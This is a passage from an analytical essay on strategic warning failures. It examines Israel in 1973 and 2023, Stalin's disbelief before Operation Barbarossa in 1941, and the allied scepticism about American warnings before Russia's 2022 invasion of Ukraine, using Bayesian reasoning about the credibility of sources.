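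In *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), Bar-Joseph calls this misunderstanding the missing link between Israel's wealth of information and its failure to mobilise. Historians still disagree about parts of the story. According to some accounts, the devices ran for a few hours several days before the war and detected nothing unusual, whereas according to The Wilson Quarterly, Zeira refused to activate them until the morning of 6 October. In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Raz examines whether Zeira deliberately misled his superiors and what chance the devices had of giving a useful warning. The second question matters more to Bar-Joseph's argument, because learning that the devices were off would have removed one of a leader's reasons for calm without providing new evidence of war.

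### Agranat: misjudging the odds and setting the bar too high

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure: stubborn adherence to the Concept, the unfounded promise of warning, and the misreading of numerous reports in the last days. It recommended removing Zeira and his head of research, Arye Shalev. It also recommended ending Elazar's appointment because, it wrote, he should have proposed a partial mobilisation at the start of that week and an extensive one by the Friday morning at the latest, "even assuming that the enemy's intentions were still not clear". By this reasoning, the enemy's forces were already large enough to require calling up reserves, whatever Elazar believed about Sadat. Copple's proposal that military planners should act on ambiguous warning follows the same logic.

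The commission judged the politicians less harshly. It held that Dayan had no duty to order more precautions than the generals recommended, and it praised Meir for mobilising on the last morning. It reasoned that both had received only one assessment, because only one body in Israel produced them.

*Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, defends the Concept as a flexible working assumption of the kind every analyst needs, rather than a dogma. Analysts can't start afresh with every report, but people who hold an assumption flexibly will look for evidence that would overturn it, especially when they have said what that evidence would be. Zeira had named such a test and then declined to run it, which counts against this defence, at least in his case.

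### Need for closure, and rival explanations

Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski traced the failure to the personalities of a few key officers, above all Zeira. In their account, these men had a strong need for cognitive closure, meaning that they wanted firm answers and disliked ambiguity. People with this trait tend to seize on an early answer and are then unlikely to change it in response to later evidence.

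The evidence is mostly testimony about how Zeira worked. His predecessor, Aharon Yariv, encouraged conflicting assessments, while Zeira tended to avoid them. The Agranat Commission praised Zeira's outstanding intellect but described him as very self-confident and ready to act as the final arbiter on intelligence. Several people in his branch, including the head of the Syrian desk and the commander of the eavesdropping unit, questioned the assessment that war was unlikely. So people could draw different conclusions from the branch's evidence, and its assessment depended partly on who made the final judgment.

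But most of this testimony came after the disaster, when colleagues had strong reason to remember Zeira as dogmatic. Psychologists normally measure need for closure with a questionnaire, which Zeira was not given in 1973. He had also inherited the Concept from the tenure of the more open-minded Yariv. Being right in May could have made someone with an ordinary need for closure just as sure of himself.

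Another explanation is that Egypt hid its plan well, even from its own officers. Israel captured and interrogated 281 Egyptian officers, and only 18 of them had known two days beforehand that an attack was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93 percent of Egyptian officers did not know*. Most officers whom Israel might have overheard that week would sincerely have talked about an exercise. This makes the analysts' interpretation easier to forgive and weakens the argument that the listening devices would have exposed the plan. It doesn't explain why Zeira kept to his "low probability" estimate after the Soviet families had left.

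A more dramatic version holds that Marwan himself was part of the deception. The journalist Ronen Bergman reached that conclusion in 2025, and the Egyptian press welcomed it, according to Ynetnews' *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy*. Mossad rejects it, and its head has called Marwan a "fantastic agent", according to Egypt Today's *Israeli media says Ashraf Marwan was 'spearhead of Egyptian deception'* (2025). Bar-Joseph had earlier examined the arguments that Marwan was a double agent in *A Question of Loyalty* and found them groundless. Those who believe the theory can point out that the warning came late and was wrong by four hours. But it named the right day and set off the mobilisation, which would be an odd thing for Egypt to arrange on the eve of a surprise attack. Even if Marwan had helped to plant the Concept, Israeli analysts still had ample evidence from other sources that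 it no longer held.

### Reforms to protect dissent

To end military intelligence's monopoly on assessment, the Agranat Commission recommended stronger analysis in Mossad, the foreign ministry and the regional commands, and an intelligence adviser for the prime minister. Zeira's successor, Shlomo Gazit, set up a small review department, known as the devil's advocate, to argue against the prevailing assessment. Since the mid-1980s the department's head has reported directly to the director of military intelligence.

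Governments carried out only part of this programme. Roll's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?* blames resistance inside the agencies and politicians who lacked the resolve to overcome it. The trauma of 1973 also impaired later analysis. When Sadat flew to Jerusalem in 1977 to begin making peace, military intelligence still thought the visit might be part of a deception. Amos Yadlin, a later director, complained that fear of another surprise had made analysts hesitant for decades.

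If a devil's advocate unit must disagree with every assessment, its disagreement is weak evidence that any particular assessment is wrong, and busy commanders learn to discount it as they would an alarm that always sounds. An analyst's unprompted disagreement is better evidence, but no special office protects that analyst. Early in 2023, the director of military intelligence wrote that his organisation had substantially absorbed the lessons of 1973. He was introducing a book about the review department, which Michael (2024), in *Intelligence Supervision*, calls important and singular.

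### Jericho Wall

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, which ruled Gaza, broke through the border and killed more than 1,200 people in Israel. This time the theory was that Israel had deterred Hamas from starting a major war. The army held to this theory even though it had Hamas's invasion plan. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had uncovered the plan and described it in a 2022 report called "Jericho Wall".

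Some officers took the plan seriously. In July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the operations division, ordered preparations for war based on it, but nothing came of the order, Ynetnews reports. Finkelman also concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it disguised the attack as a drill or if Israelis misread its heightened readiness as fear of an Israeli attack.

A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, whom the press calls W., saw signs that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. She told the intelligence officer of the army's Gaza Division, who called it a "completely imaginary scenario". In late September 2023 she raised the alarm again over unusual activity, and he put off the discussion until after the festival of Sukkot. The attack came on the holiday that closes the festival. In October 2026, Israel's High Court allowed the press to name him as Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror,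 according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. Like Siman-Tov fifty years earlier, W. took her warnings to a field command's intelligence officer who already had a theory.

### The last night

Military intelligence and Southern Command received at least five warning signs on the evening and night before the 2023 attack, and officers explained each of them away, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. One sign was that Hamas fighters switched on dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel.

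Hamas had activated SIM cards before, and each time it had turned out to be training. How reassuring that was depends on how similar the earlier cases were, and accounts conflict. According to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, counted 45 cards in its inquiry and said that Hamas had activated a similar number a year earlier. But Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) describes far more cards than before, over a wider area. If that is right, officers repeated the mistake of 1973 by treating an event of unprecedented size as a familiar one.

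A military intelligence inquiry quoted by Israel Hayom (2026) found that officers had read the signs as an exercise or as preparation for an Israeli attack. Finkelman, who by then headed Southern Command, had predicted both misreadings. During the night, he said the army had decided to act cautiously to avoid revealing its sources or provoking a miscalculation.

Those costs were real and raised the threshold for any step that Hamas could see, but they didn't apply to a telephone call. Yet the head of operations, Shlomi Binder, heard of the unusual activity only at 2:30 in the morning, five hours after the first signs, and nobody had briefed him on Jericho Wall, according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*.

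### What the inquiries found

The army published its first findings in February 2025. According to the Center for Israel Education (2025), they included a lack of critical internal review of assessments, as well as the misjudgment of Hamas. The army still had a devil's-advocate department when the attack came, so having one was not enough. In November 2025, a panel of former officers under Sami Turgeman that had reviewed 25 earlier inquiries concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of information. Direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", the panel wrote, according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. The panel knew the outcome, which makes any sign look clearer, but the complaint that nobody followed up Jericho Wall in an orderly way doesn't depend on hindsight.

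Researchers disagree about how closely 2023 resembles 1973. Kuperwasser, in *The "Perfect Storm"*, holds that Israel again had the information and misjudged it because of a deeply rooted false theory. Bar-Joseph (2025), in *Between Two Failures*, agrees about the theory but thinks intelligence collection also failed badly, unlike in 1973. The difference matters in practice because more open debate among analysts cannot make up for a failure to recruit sources.

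Stein (2024), in *Bringing Politics Back In*, argues that psychological and organisational explanations neglect political leaders, whose priorities determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore a warning. The military inquiries cannot test this claim. Another panel, under Roni Numa, was still investigating in July 2026 why the army had failed to understand Hamas's plans, and its mandate excludes politicians, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*. In 1973 the government set up the Agranat Commission within a month of the ceasefire. Israel's parliament first approved a bill for a state inquiry into 7 October on 25 November 2026, by 65 votes to 50, and the bill must pass three more readings, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

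## Suspicion of the messenger's motives: Stalin in 1941

Israeli analysts found harmless explanations for what the enemy was doing. Joseph Stalin did the same in 1941, but he also dismissed the people who warned him, asking who would gain if he believed them. Germany and the Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, which Germany broke on 22 June 1941 with Operation Barbarossa. At least three million German soldiers invaded, and they soon encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops. By one count, Stalin had received 87 separate, credible warnings (Steury, 2006, reviewing *What Stalin Knew* by the retired CIA officer David Murphy).

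### What Stalin was told

Many of the warnings mixed truth with error. On 29 December 1940 the Soviet military attaché in Berlin reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for a war with the Soviet Union that would begin in March 1941. Hitler had signed the plan for Barbarossa eleven days earlier. But the attaché's source had not seen the plan, and the Russian historian Meltyukhov points out in *Stalin's Missed Chance* that it set 15 May as the approximate date for completing preparations. In January the source added that Germany expected to defeat Britain in the spring and then turn east. This was also wrong, because Hitler planned to defeat the Soviet Union before the war with Britain was over.

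On 20 March 1941, Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, summarised the reports. He began by saying that most of the reports predicting war that spring came from British and American sources, and that these sources wanted to damage Soviet relations with Germany. According to the memoirs of Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the general staff, Golikov described the likely German lines of attack quite accurately. He then concluded that Germany would probably not attack until it had beaten Britain or made peace with it.

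In April the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, sent Stalin a short message about German armoured divisions that had begun moving from Romania towards southern Poland. The information came from decrypted German signals, but Churchill attributed it to a trusted agent to conceal the codebreaking. The message was accurate but gave no date for an attack.

Richard Sorge, a German journalist who spied for Soviet military intelligence in Tokyo, got much of his information from the German embassy. According to Weapons and Warfare, his last message before the invasion, which his radio operator sent on 21 June, quoted the German ambassador as calling war "inevitable" but gave no date. Popular accounts nonetheless credit Sorge with naming the exact day. Meltyukhov finds many inaccurate and contradictory statements in Sorge's reports and argues that he unwittingly passed on German disinformation.

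By 21 June at least fourteen reported dates for the invasion had passed. Some may have been correct when the spies sent them. Rossi (1949), in *The Russo-German Alliance*, writes that Hitler had originally agreed to attack on 15 May but later postponed the invasion.

On 16 June a warning arrived from an officer in the German air ministry. Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the state security commissariat, recalled in a 1970 memoir, translated as *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), that Stalin summoned him and his superior, Vsevolod Merkulov, the next day and asked what kind of man the source was. Fitin answered that he was a German who shared their ideology, worked in the ministry and was very well informed. After a long pause Stalin replied, "Disinformation! You are free to go." According to Roberts's *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (2018), Stalin also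 wrote on an intelligence report that a Luftwaffe source was a "disinformer" and added an obscenity about the man's mother. Fitin recalled that the warning named 22 June, but the text that Russian archivists later published contains no date for the attack, only a warning that it could come at any time.

Not all the evidence came from spies. German aircraft flew hundreds of reconnaissance missions over Soviet territory before the invasion. On 20 June the head of the port of Riga reported that all 25 German ships there were preparing to leave the next day without finishing loading or unloading. On the evening of 21 June a Soviet spy inside the German embassy in Moscow reported that staff expected war that night. Zhukov then telephoned to say that a German soldier had crossed the border and warned of an invasion within hours. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the man to provoke a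 conflict.

### Who gained from the warning

Stalin was right to suspect that Britain was trying to manipulate him. Britain was fighting Germany without a major ally in Europe and wanted the Soviet Union to join the war. According to War History Online, Churchill warned Stalin about Hitler in 1940, before Britain had any evidence of a planned invasion. In May 1941 Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Britain on his own initiative to seek peace. Roberts writes that the British kept Hess isolated and spread rumours that he had come to arrange an alliance against the Soviet Union.

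A British warning was weak evidence if Britain would have sent it whether or not an attack was coming. Suppose Stalin put the chance of a German attack that summer at 20%, and Britain was certain to warn him if an attack was coming and 90% likely to warn him if not. By Bayes' rule, a British warning should have raised his estimate to only about 22%.

But this reasoning never justifies lowering the estimate. A source who wants to be believed may tell the truth when it suits them, and a German attack in 1941 suited Britain very well. Stalin also suspected people who had no obvious link to Britain. When a Czech agent warned in April of German operations against the Soviet Union, Stalin called him an "English provocateur" and ordered his punishment, according to Global Village Space.

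Stalin had a separate reason to doubt Germans. He believed that a war party in the German army was scheming against a peace party and might try to force Hitler into war, according to *Hitler's ideal war weapon* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion*. Some Germans did advocate peace, including the ambassador in Moscow, but they had no influence on Hitler's plans. Stalin's theory allowed him to treat a deserter or a border incident as the generals' work. He could now find a motive for deception behind almost any warning, whether it came from Britain, Germany or his own spies, whom either side might have fooled.

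Stalin would have done better to ask how much more likely each report was if an attack was coming than if it wasn't. Suppose that, even allowing for false deserters, a soldier with that story was five times as likely to appear on the eve of a real invasion. The soldier's arrival would then have raised a 20% estimate of the chance of an attack to about 56%.

### Two fronts and the missing ultimatum

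Stalin also reasoned that Hitler would not attack him before defeating Britain, because Germany had lost the First World War by fighting on two fronts. The lesson was sound, but it applied poorly to 1941. France had surrendered a year earlier, and by early June German forces had driven the British out of Greece and Crete. Germany still had to fight Britain at sea, in the air and in North Africa, but anyone following the war could have known that there was no large army in western Europe to attack it from behind.

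Hitler also saw the link between the two wars differently than Stalin did. According to a passage Rossi quotes, he thought Britain would try to turn Russian strength against Germany, and concluded that he must eliminate the threat at the start. The British interest that made Stalin distrust the warnings was therefore one of Hitler's reasons for attacking. Stalin could not have known Hitler's private reasoning, but he could have considered that Hitler might weigh the risks differently. Gorodetsky and Roberts both argue that Stalin projected his own way of thinking onto Hitler.

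Blackmail was the most persuasive harmless explanation for the German troops on the border. Germany could not hide them, so its deception campaign suggested that they were there to enforce a demand Hitler would soon make for territory or economic concessions. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, told British contacts that he had drawn up a list of demands. Officials under the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, spread a rumour that Germany would ask for a 99-year lease on Ukraine.

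The theory that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before attacking fitted what Stalin knew of him. Hitler had made demands on Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland before sending in troops, and Stalin had likewise made demands on Finland before invading it in 1939. Many British officials also believed the theory, some of them even after decrypted messages had revealed German war orders. But Hitler had invaded the Netherlands and Belgium in 1940 and Yugoslavia in April 1941 without first presenting demands, so the recent precedents were mixed.

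Poor estimates of German strength made blackmail look more plausible. Golikov estimated that only 120 to 122 of roughly 285 German divisions were opposite the Soviet Union, about as many as he thought Germany was keeping for use against Britain. There were actually around 200 divisions on the Soviet border, 154 of them German and the rest from Germany's allies. Meltyukhov notes that Soviet intelligence had for years overestimated the size of Germany's forces. This made the share of those forces on the Soviet border seem smaller than it was.

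Both theories predicted a build-up, so counting troops could not settle which was right. Contact with Berlin was a better test, since a blackmailer has to present his demands. On 14 June the Soviet news agency TASS announced that Germany was keeping to the pact, but Stalin got no useful reply. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, asked to visit Berlin, and Goebbels noted in his diary on 18 June that the Germans had put him off. On 21 June the German foreign minister avoided the Soviet ambassador, who was trying to deliver a protest about border violations. By then the German army was in place and the Soviets were almost asking for terms. Stalin kept waiting, even though each day without demands made blackmail less likely.

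### What subordinates learned to write

Stalin's disbelief also affected the reports that reached him. Golikov's predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had a reputation for telling Stalin unwelcome truths. In April 1940 he rejected Stalin's claim that poor intelligence was to blame for the Red Army's heavy losses in the war against Finland. In June he warned that Germany would start preparing to invade the Soviet Union as soon as France fell. Stalin dismissed him in July. The secret police arrested him five days after the German invasion and shot him in October 1941, along with a large group of other officers.

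Most of the Barbarossa warnings came after Stalin had dismissed Proskurov, although some popular accounts imply that he dismissed him for passing them on. Proskurov's stand over Finland may have mattered more. The exact reason made little difference to Golikov, because Stalin's regime had shot, or would soon shoot, five men who had held the job before him. Golikov kept his post up to the invasion and later became a marshal. According to Bar-Joseph's *Response to Geoffrey Roberts, Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (2018), Golikov admitted in 1965, "I distorted intelligence to please Stalin because I feared him."

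Golikov could have been excusing his own poor judgment, since by 1965 it was safe to blame Stalin. But other officials' reports fit the same pattern. Anderson (2000), also reviewing *Grand Delusion*, describes reports that combined accurate facts about German deployments with reassuring predictions about Germany's intentions. On 2 June Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, told Stalin in detail where German troops were. He then wrote that if Germany really wanted war with the Soviet Union, it would probably first reach an agreement with Britain.

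Roberts objects that Stalin received plenty of unwelcome intelligence and did not stop the flow. That is true of factual reports. Golikov's service sent the leadership at least 95 messages about the German build-up between July 1940 and June 1941. But a subordinate could report a division's location without taking a position on what it meant. Stating a conclusion was more dangerous, so officials had the strongest reason to make their conclusions match what Stalin wanted.

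Stalin could then read these conclusions as support for his own. On 21 June his ambassador in London, Ivan Maisky, wrote that he still considered a German attack unlikely, although the British had given him intelligence on German troop concentrations. If an official will call an attack unlikely whatever he thinks, his assessment is no evidence of whether one is coming, just as a British warning would be no evidence if Britain would have sent it regardless. Stalin discounted British warnings because Britain had an interest in what he believed, but he doesn't seem to have applied the same test to officials who feared for their lives.

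Even Fitin, who had told Stalin there was no reason to doubt the air ministry source, began to waver after the meeting, though Stalin had given him no new evidence about the source. He and Merkulov immediately telegraphed Berlin to have the message verified, and by his own account he spent the following days wondering whether it really was disinformation. No reply came before the invasion.

### Blindness, misjudgment or distortion

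In Steury's summary, Murphy argues that the intelligence services did their job well and that Stalin alone was responsible for ignoring them. Steury broadly agrees but thinks Murphy too readily counts every report as a sign of the invasion. German troop movements in July 1940, for example, were not necessarily connected with it. Meltyukhov adds that editors have tended to publish the reports that later proved correct. Without a count of contrary reports, the figure of 87 warnings is a poor guide to how strong the evidence looked at the time.

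Gorodetsky treats the failure as mainly a reasoned misjudgment, in which ambiguous intelligence reinforced rational assumptions. The British officials who believed in an ultimatum are good evidence for this view, because they did not share Stalin's personality and had no reason to fear him. Gorodetsky still holds Stalin responsible for clinging to his hopes and terrifying his advisers.

*Conscious Action and Intelligence Failure* (Levy and Bar-Joseph, 2009) focuses on deliberate conduct, which would include an intelligence chief knowingly distorting his reports. Golikov's admission is the most direct evidence of such distortion, but it can explain only part of the failure, because Stalin himself also rejected warnings that nobody had softened, including Fitin's.

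In a 2018 exchange over Stalin's personality, Roberts argued that Stalin had a political rationale and authorised many measures to strengthen the western districts. Bar-Joseph responded by attributing the failure to paranoia, conspiratorial thinking and a strong need for cognitive closure, the trait he also saw in Eli Zeira in 1973. He asked why Zhukov and the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, thought war highly likely in 1941 when they wanted to avoid it as much as Stalin did.

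Bar-Joseph asks a good question, although much of what we know about the generals' views comes from memoirs written after the war. His other argument, that fear of British deception cannot explain why Stalin discounted the threat from nearly four million soldiers, is weaker, because Stalin accepted that the soldiers were there and thought they had come to extort concessions. Reasoned misjudgment explains his position well in the spring but poorly in the last week before the invasion, when no demands had arrived and he still suspected almost everyone who brought him news.

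Roberts also suggests that Stalin delayed less because he disbelieved the warnings than because he expected the Red Army to hold the Germans at the frontier even if he was wrong about the timing. In terms of the action threshold, he would then have underestimated the harm from a miss. Weapons and Warfare gives a nearly opposite account, in which Stalin had so little confidence in his army that he desperately needed the ultimatum theory to be true. Either account could explain the delay, but his response to Fitin's source shows that he disbelieved at least some of the warnings.

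A former Soviet officer writing as Viktor Suvorov claimed that Hitler's invasion narrowly pre-empted a Soviet attack. Most historians reject this claim, though Meltyukhov also argues that Stalin was preparing an offensive.

### The fear of provoking Hitler

Gorodetsky doubts that Stalin had any safe alternative. Stalin regarded general mobilisation as close to a declaration of war, and in 1914 Germany had declared war on Russia two days after Russia ordered general mobilisation. The simple formula for the action threshold leaves out the risk that acting on a warning could itself start the war.

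A rough calculation shows how much the risk of provocation could matter. Suppose a war that caught the army unprepared would do 100 units of harm, and a war for which it had mobilised would do 60. If mobilising carried no risk of provocation and did little harm in itself, it would be worthwhile even at a low probability of attack. But suppose it had a 50% chance of provoking an attack that Hitler would not otherwise have made. Stalin should then have mobilised only if he thought the chance of an attack without mobilisation was above about 43%. With a 10% chance of provocation, the threshold falls to about 13%.

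Hitler had already decided to attack, so there was little risk of provoking him into it. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the second-ranking official in the German foreign ministry, worried in his diary that Stalin might upset the plan with a generous last-minute offer. Stalin could not have known this, but he applied his fear of provocation too widely. Secret preparations carried much less risk than general mobilisation. He allowed some, including covert troop movements to the west and, at a late stage, the camouflage of airfields, but he would not let the troops take up their firing positions.

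Stalin's caution also helped the Germans prepare. He ordered his forces not to shoot down German reconnaissance aircraft, partly to avoid an incident and partly, it seems, to let the Germans see how strong the Red Army was. The Germans used the flights to study the airfields and troop positions they were about to attack. Bar-Joseph quotes Murphy's view that allowing the flights was "probably the single greatest error" Stalin made in the year before the invasion.

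On the evening of 21 June, Timoshenko and Zhukov urged Stalin to put the border troops on high alert. He approved a directive warning of a possible surprise attack on 22 or 23 June, but it also told commanders not to respond to provocations. It went out after midnight, hours before the invasion. When aides woke Stalin with the news, he insisted that German generals must be acting without Hitler, according to Mallinson (2021). Hours passed before he ordered a general counter-attack.

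Any leader can face the same difficulty when a warning comes from an ally, an agency or a supplier that would benefit if he acted on it. This suspicion concerns the source's motives rather than its past errors, so a good record doesn't remove it. Evidence that the source's interests cannot explain, such as ships leaving port half loaded, does help. Fear of provocation is harder to overcome, because disbelieving the warning lets a leader avoid choosing between a step that could start a war and knowingly leaving his army exposed.

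## Suspicion of the messenger's record: Ukraine in 2022

Stalin doubted British warnings because Britain stood to gain from them. Eighty years later, several governments doubted American and British warnings about Russia, partly because both countries had been badly wrong about Iraq, which they invaded in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that it turned out not to have. On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine on several fronts, much as American officials had been privately predicting since the previous autumn.

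### What Washington and London knew and shared

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021. President Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in June, and the White House thought the crisis had passed, according to *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College study (Jones, 2026). In September Russia held a large exercise called Zapad-21, partly in Belarus. British officials became worried when important units stayed in Belarus afterwards with large stocks of ammunition (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024, *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*).

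In mid-October 2021 Biden's advisers showed him evidence from intercepted communications, human sources and satellites. They described a Russian plan to attack on several fronts in winter, seize Kyiv within days and replace President Volodymyr Zelensky's government. British intelligence agreed, though some officials in Washington still thought Russia only wanted to intimidate Ukraine.

Biden warned the French, German, Italian and British leaders at the end of October 2021, and only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. On 2 November Secretary of State Antony Blinken briefed Zelensky privately. Later that month Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors. The British, Canadian and Baltic ambassadors accepted her assessment, while others thought the Russian build-up was an exercise or a way of applying pressure.

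The Americans held back most of their raw intelligence to protect their sources. When Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, pressed for details in mid-November, he got none. On 12 January, the CIA's director, William Burns, told Zelensky that Russia intended to seize Hostomel airport, north-west of Kyiv, and fly in troops. Kuleba learned only on 22 February which units would attack, what their targets were and in what order they would strike.

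Accounts differ on how sure the Americans were that Putin had decided to invade. Jones writes that Burns left Moscow after a visit in early November believing that Putin had made up his mind. But in December the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Putin had not yet decided, and Gustafson and colleagues write that this remained the dominant view into January. Biden first said he was convinced on 18 February. Several former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted the United States could listen to Putin himself. They thought it had probably intercepted the communications of the officials and officers who had to carry out his orders.

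### The shadow of Iraq

Blinken addressed the problem of Iraq at the UN Security Council on 17 February, acknowledging that some people recalled "previous instances where intelligence ultimately did not bear out". Colin Powell, an earlier secretary of state, had presented the case against Iraq to the same council nineteen years before.

A source's past error is a good reason to give its warnings less weight, but rarely a reason to ignore them. Suppose an official put the chance of an invasion at 20%. Before Iraq, he would have thought an American warning nine times as likely when an invasion was coming as when one was not, so the warning would have raised his estimate to about 69%. If Iraq lowered that ratio to three, the warning would still have raised his estimate to about 43%, easily enough to start making plans.

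The intelligence failure over Iraq explains why governments demanded proof of the American warning better than it explains who believed it. Britain had been just as wrong about Iraq in 2003, but its government was the most convinced in Europe apart from the Baltic states. Ukraine's military intelligence service had worked closely with the CIA for years and trusted it. Its head, Kyrylo Budanov, said in November 2021 that his estimate of when Russia would invade was almost the same as the Americans'. The French and German officials who later explained their doubts mostly talked about Russia, not Iraq.

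The Americans also made new errors that winter. Officials thought an invasion was likely on 20 January, and Biden later told allies that it could come on 16 February. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in 2023 that the British and Americans had got the timing right after getting it wrong on previous occasions. But a missed date is weak evidence against an invasion, because an attacker whose troops are in place can wait until a few hours before the attack to give the final order.

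### Agreement about the troops, disagreement about Putin

The argument was about what Putin would do with the Russian troops near the border. Commercial satellites had photographed them, so nobody needed to trust American intelligence to know they were there. The general who later took charge of France's military intelligence service said the service had a "clear and comprehensive" understanding of the build-up.

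General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, recalled after the invasion that "the Americans said that the Russians were going to attack." His own services thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They expected Russia to wait for better weather before any attack, and changed their minds only on the evening before the invasion, when NATO allies gave them further intelligence. By then NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, was certain that the attack would come within hours, according to Space War's *'We knew'* (2023).

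In late January Kahl said that Russia was ready to attack but that the decision had "not yet been made". Sullivan had said nearly the same in December. Shortly before the invasion, however, Kahl reportedly told Burns that it would not happen. Other European officials told journalists that they refused to believe in an invasion because it "would be such a mistake by Putin".

The sceptics were mistaken, although they had judged well how much Russia would lose. By August 2023 American officials privately put Russian losses at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. French and German officials had also correctly told Haines that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had assembled. But the sceptics wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation. Gustafson and colleagues call this mirror imaging, meaning that analysts attribute their own reasoning to an adversary. Putin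 seems to have expected little resistance, and his troops packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. A better estimate of Russia's likely losses would only have made the sceptics more confident that he was bluffing.

Knowing Russia well protected experts from this error less than one might expect, because the invasion surprised even members of the Russian government and armed forces. American analysts were puzzled to find that Moscow had not given its war plans to the field commanders who would carry them out. A specialist with good contacts in Moscow could therefore have heard sincere denials, just as Israel could have heard them from most Egyptian officers in 1973.

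### The price of public alarm

Zelensky had reasons to play down the warnings even if he believed them. In January he asked Biden to "calm down the messaging" because talk of invasion was causing panic in the markets. Estimates of the cost to Ukraine exceeded $15 billion. He also worried that a full mobilisation would let Putin claim that Ukraine was provoking a fight.

The economic cost alone would have justified holding back only if an invasion was very unlikely. Suppose a public alarm would cost Ukraine $15 billion if no attack came, but leave it $135 billion better off if one did. Raising the alarm would then be worthwhile if the probability of an invasion was above 10%. Zelensky could still defend holding back at a higher probability if he thought alarm would weaken the country's defences. He later argued that chaos would have made people flee and let the Russians "devour us".

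There is better evidence that Zelensky also disbelieved the warnings. When Biden told him that Kyiv was Russia's likely target, he reportedly answered, "No they aren't", and an intelligence adviser close to him thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. In October 2026 Zelensky told the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, "We could not imagine that a full-scale invasion would begin." According to the Ukrainian news site DSnews (2026), he had expected something like the earlier occupations of Crimea and parts of eastern Ukraine. The site objected that he must have seen how Russian bombing destroyed Grozny and Aleppo.

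This admission deserves some weight, because a president would look better if he had believed the warnings and kept quiet to prevent panic. But he also put some of the responsibility on Ukraine's partners, arguing in the same interview that they should have taken preventive measures to bring Putin to the negotiating table, as NV reported.

Zelensky also compared what the Americans said with what they did. After Blinken's briefing in November, he thought the information was too vague. He also reasoned that if the danger was so urgent, Washington, which had supplied mainly defensive weapons, should have sent advanced ones much earlier. This was a fair test of whether the Americans believed their own warning, but they had other reasons to hold back, including fear of a direct conflict with Russia.

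Ukraine prepared, but largely for a smaller war. Its commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, pressed for faster mobilisation but met what he called political barriers. Senior officers expected the main attack in the eastern region of Donbas, where fighting had continued since 2014, and thought the troops north of Kyiv were a diversion. Russia therefore began with a twelve-to-one advantage in the north. It also achieved tactical surprise at Hostomel, the airport Burns had named six weeks earlier, but Ukrainian counter-attacks kept it from using the airport as planned.

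### Publishing the evidence

Because allies doubted what they heard in private, the Biden administration began publishing intelligence. Officials proposed items for release, and the intelligence agencies decided which they could declassify without exposing a source. *When Diplomacy Goes to War* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2023) describes this as a lesson from 2014, when Washington was slow to warn about the Russian soldiers without insignia who were taking over Crimea.

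On 3 December 2021 US officials gave The Washington Post a declassified document and satellite images, and predicted a Russian offensive early in 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops. In January they said Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own side as a pretext for war, and later that it was moving blood supplies towards the border. On 3 February they described a Russian plan to film a fake massacre, with actors playing mourners.

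Most of what Washington could safely publish was evidence of the Russian build-up, which few people disputed. The best evidence of Putin's intentions came from the sources the government most needed to protect. Some releases did help to show intention, such as those about blood supplies, which Russia would have needed less if it were only bluffing. When Russia claimed in mid-February to be withdrawing troops, American officials said that it had added perhaps 7,000. In 1973, by contrast, Egypt's announcement that it was releasing reservists had reassured Israeli analysts.

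It is hard to identify anyone who was persuaded by publication alone. Jones writes that continuous sharing and events on the ground convinced some NATO members, or at least made them willing to plan, but those governments were also receiving private briefings at the time. Intelligence from allies convinced France's military intelligence service, and neither Kahl nor Zelensky seems to have been convinced before the attack. In January, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had dismissed the warnings as "hysteria", according to Michigan Public (2022).

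The most useful agreement came after about a month of briefings, when the allies accepted that they could disagree about the intelligence but would start planning in case it was right. Planning required so little of them that even the doubters had good reason to take part. This preparation helped the allies respond quickly with sanctions and weapons. The invasion removed any remaining doubt, so their unity afterwards is poor evidence that the public releases had worked.

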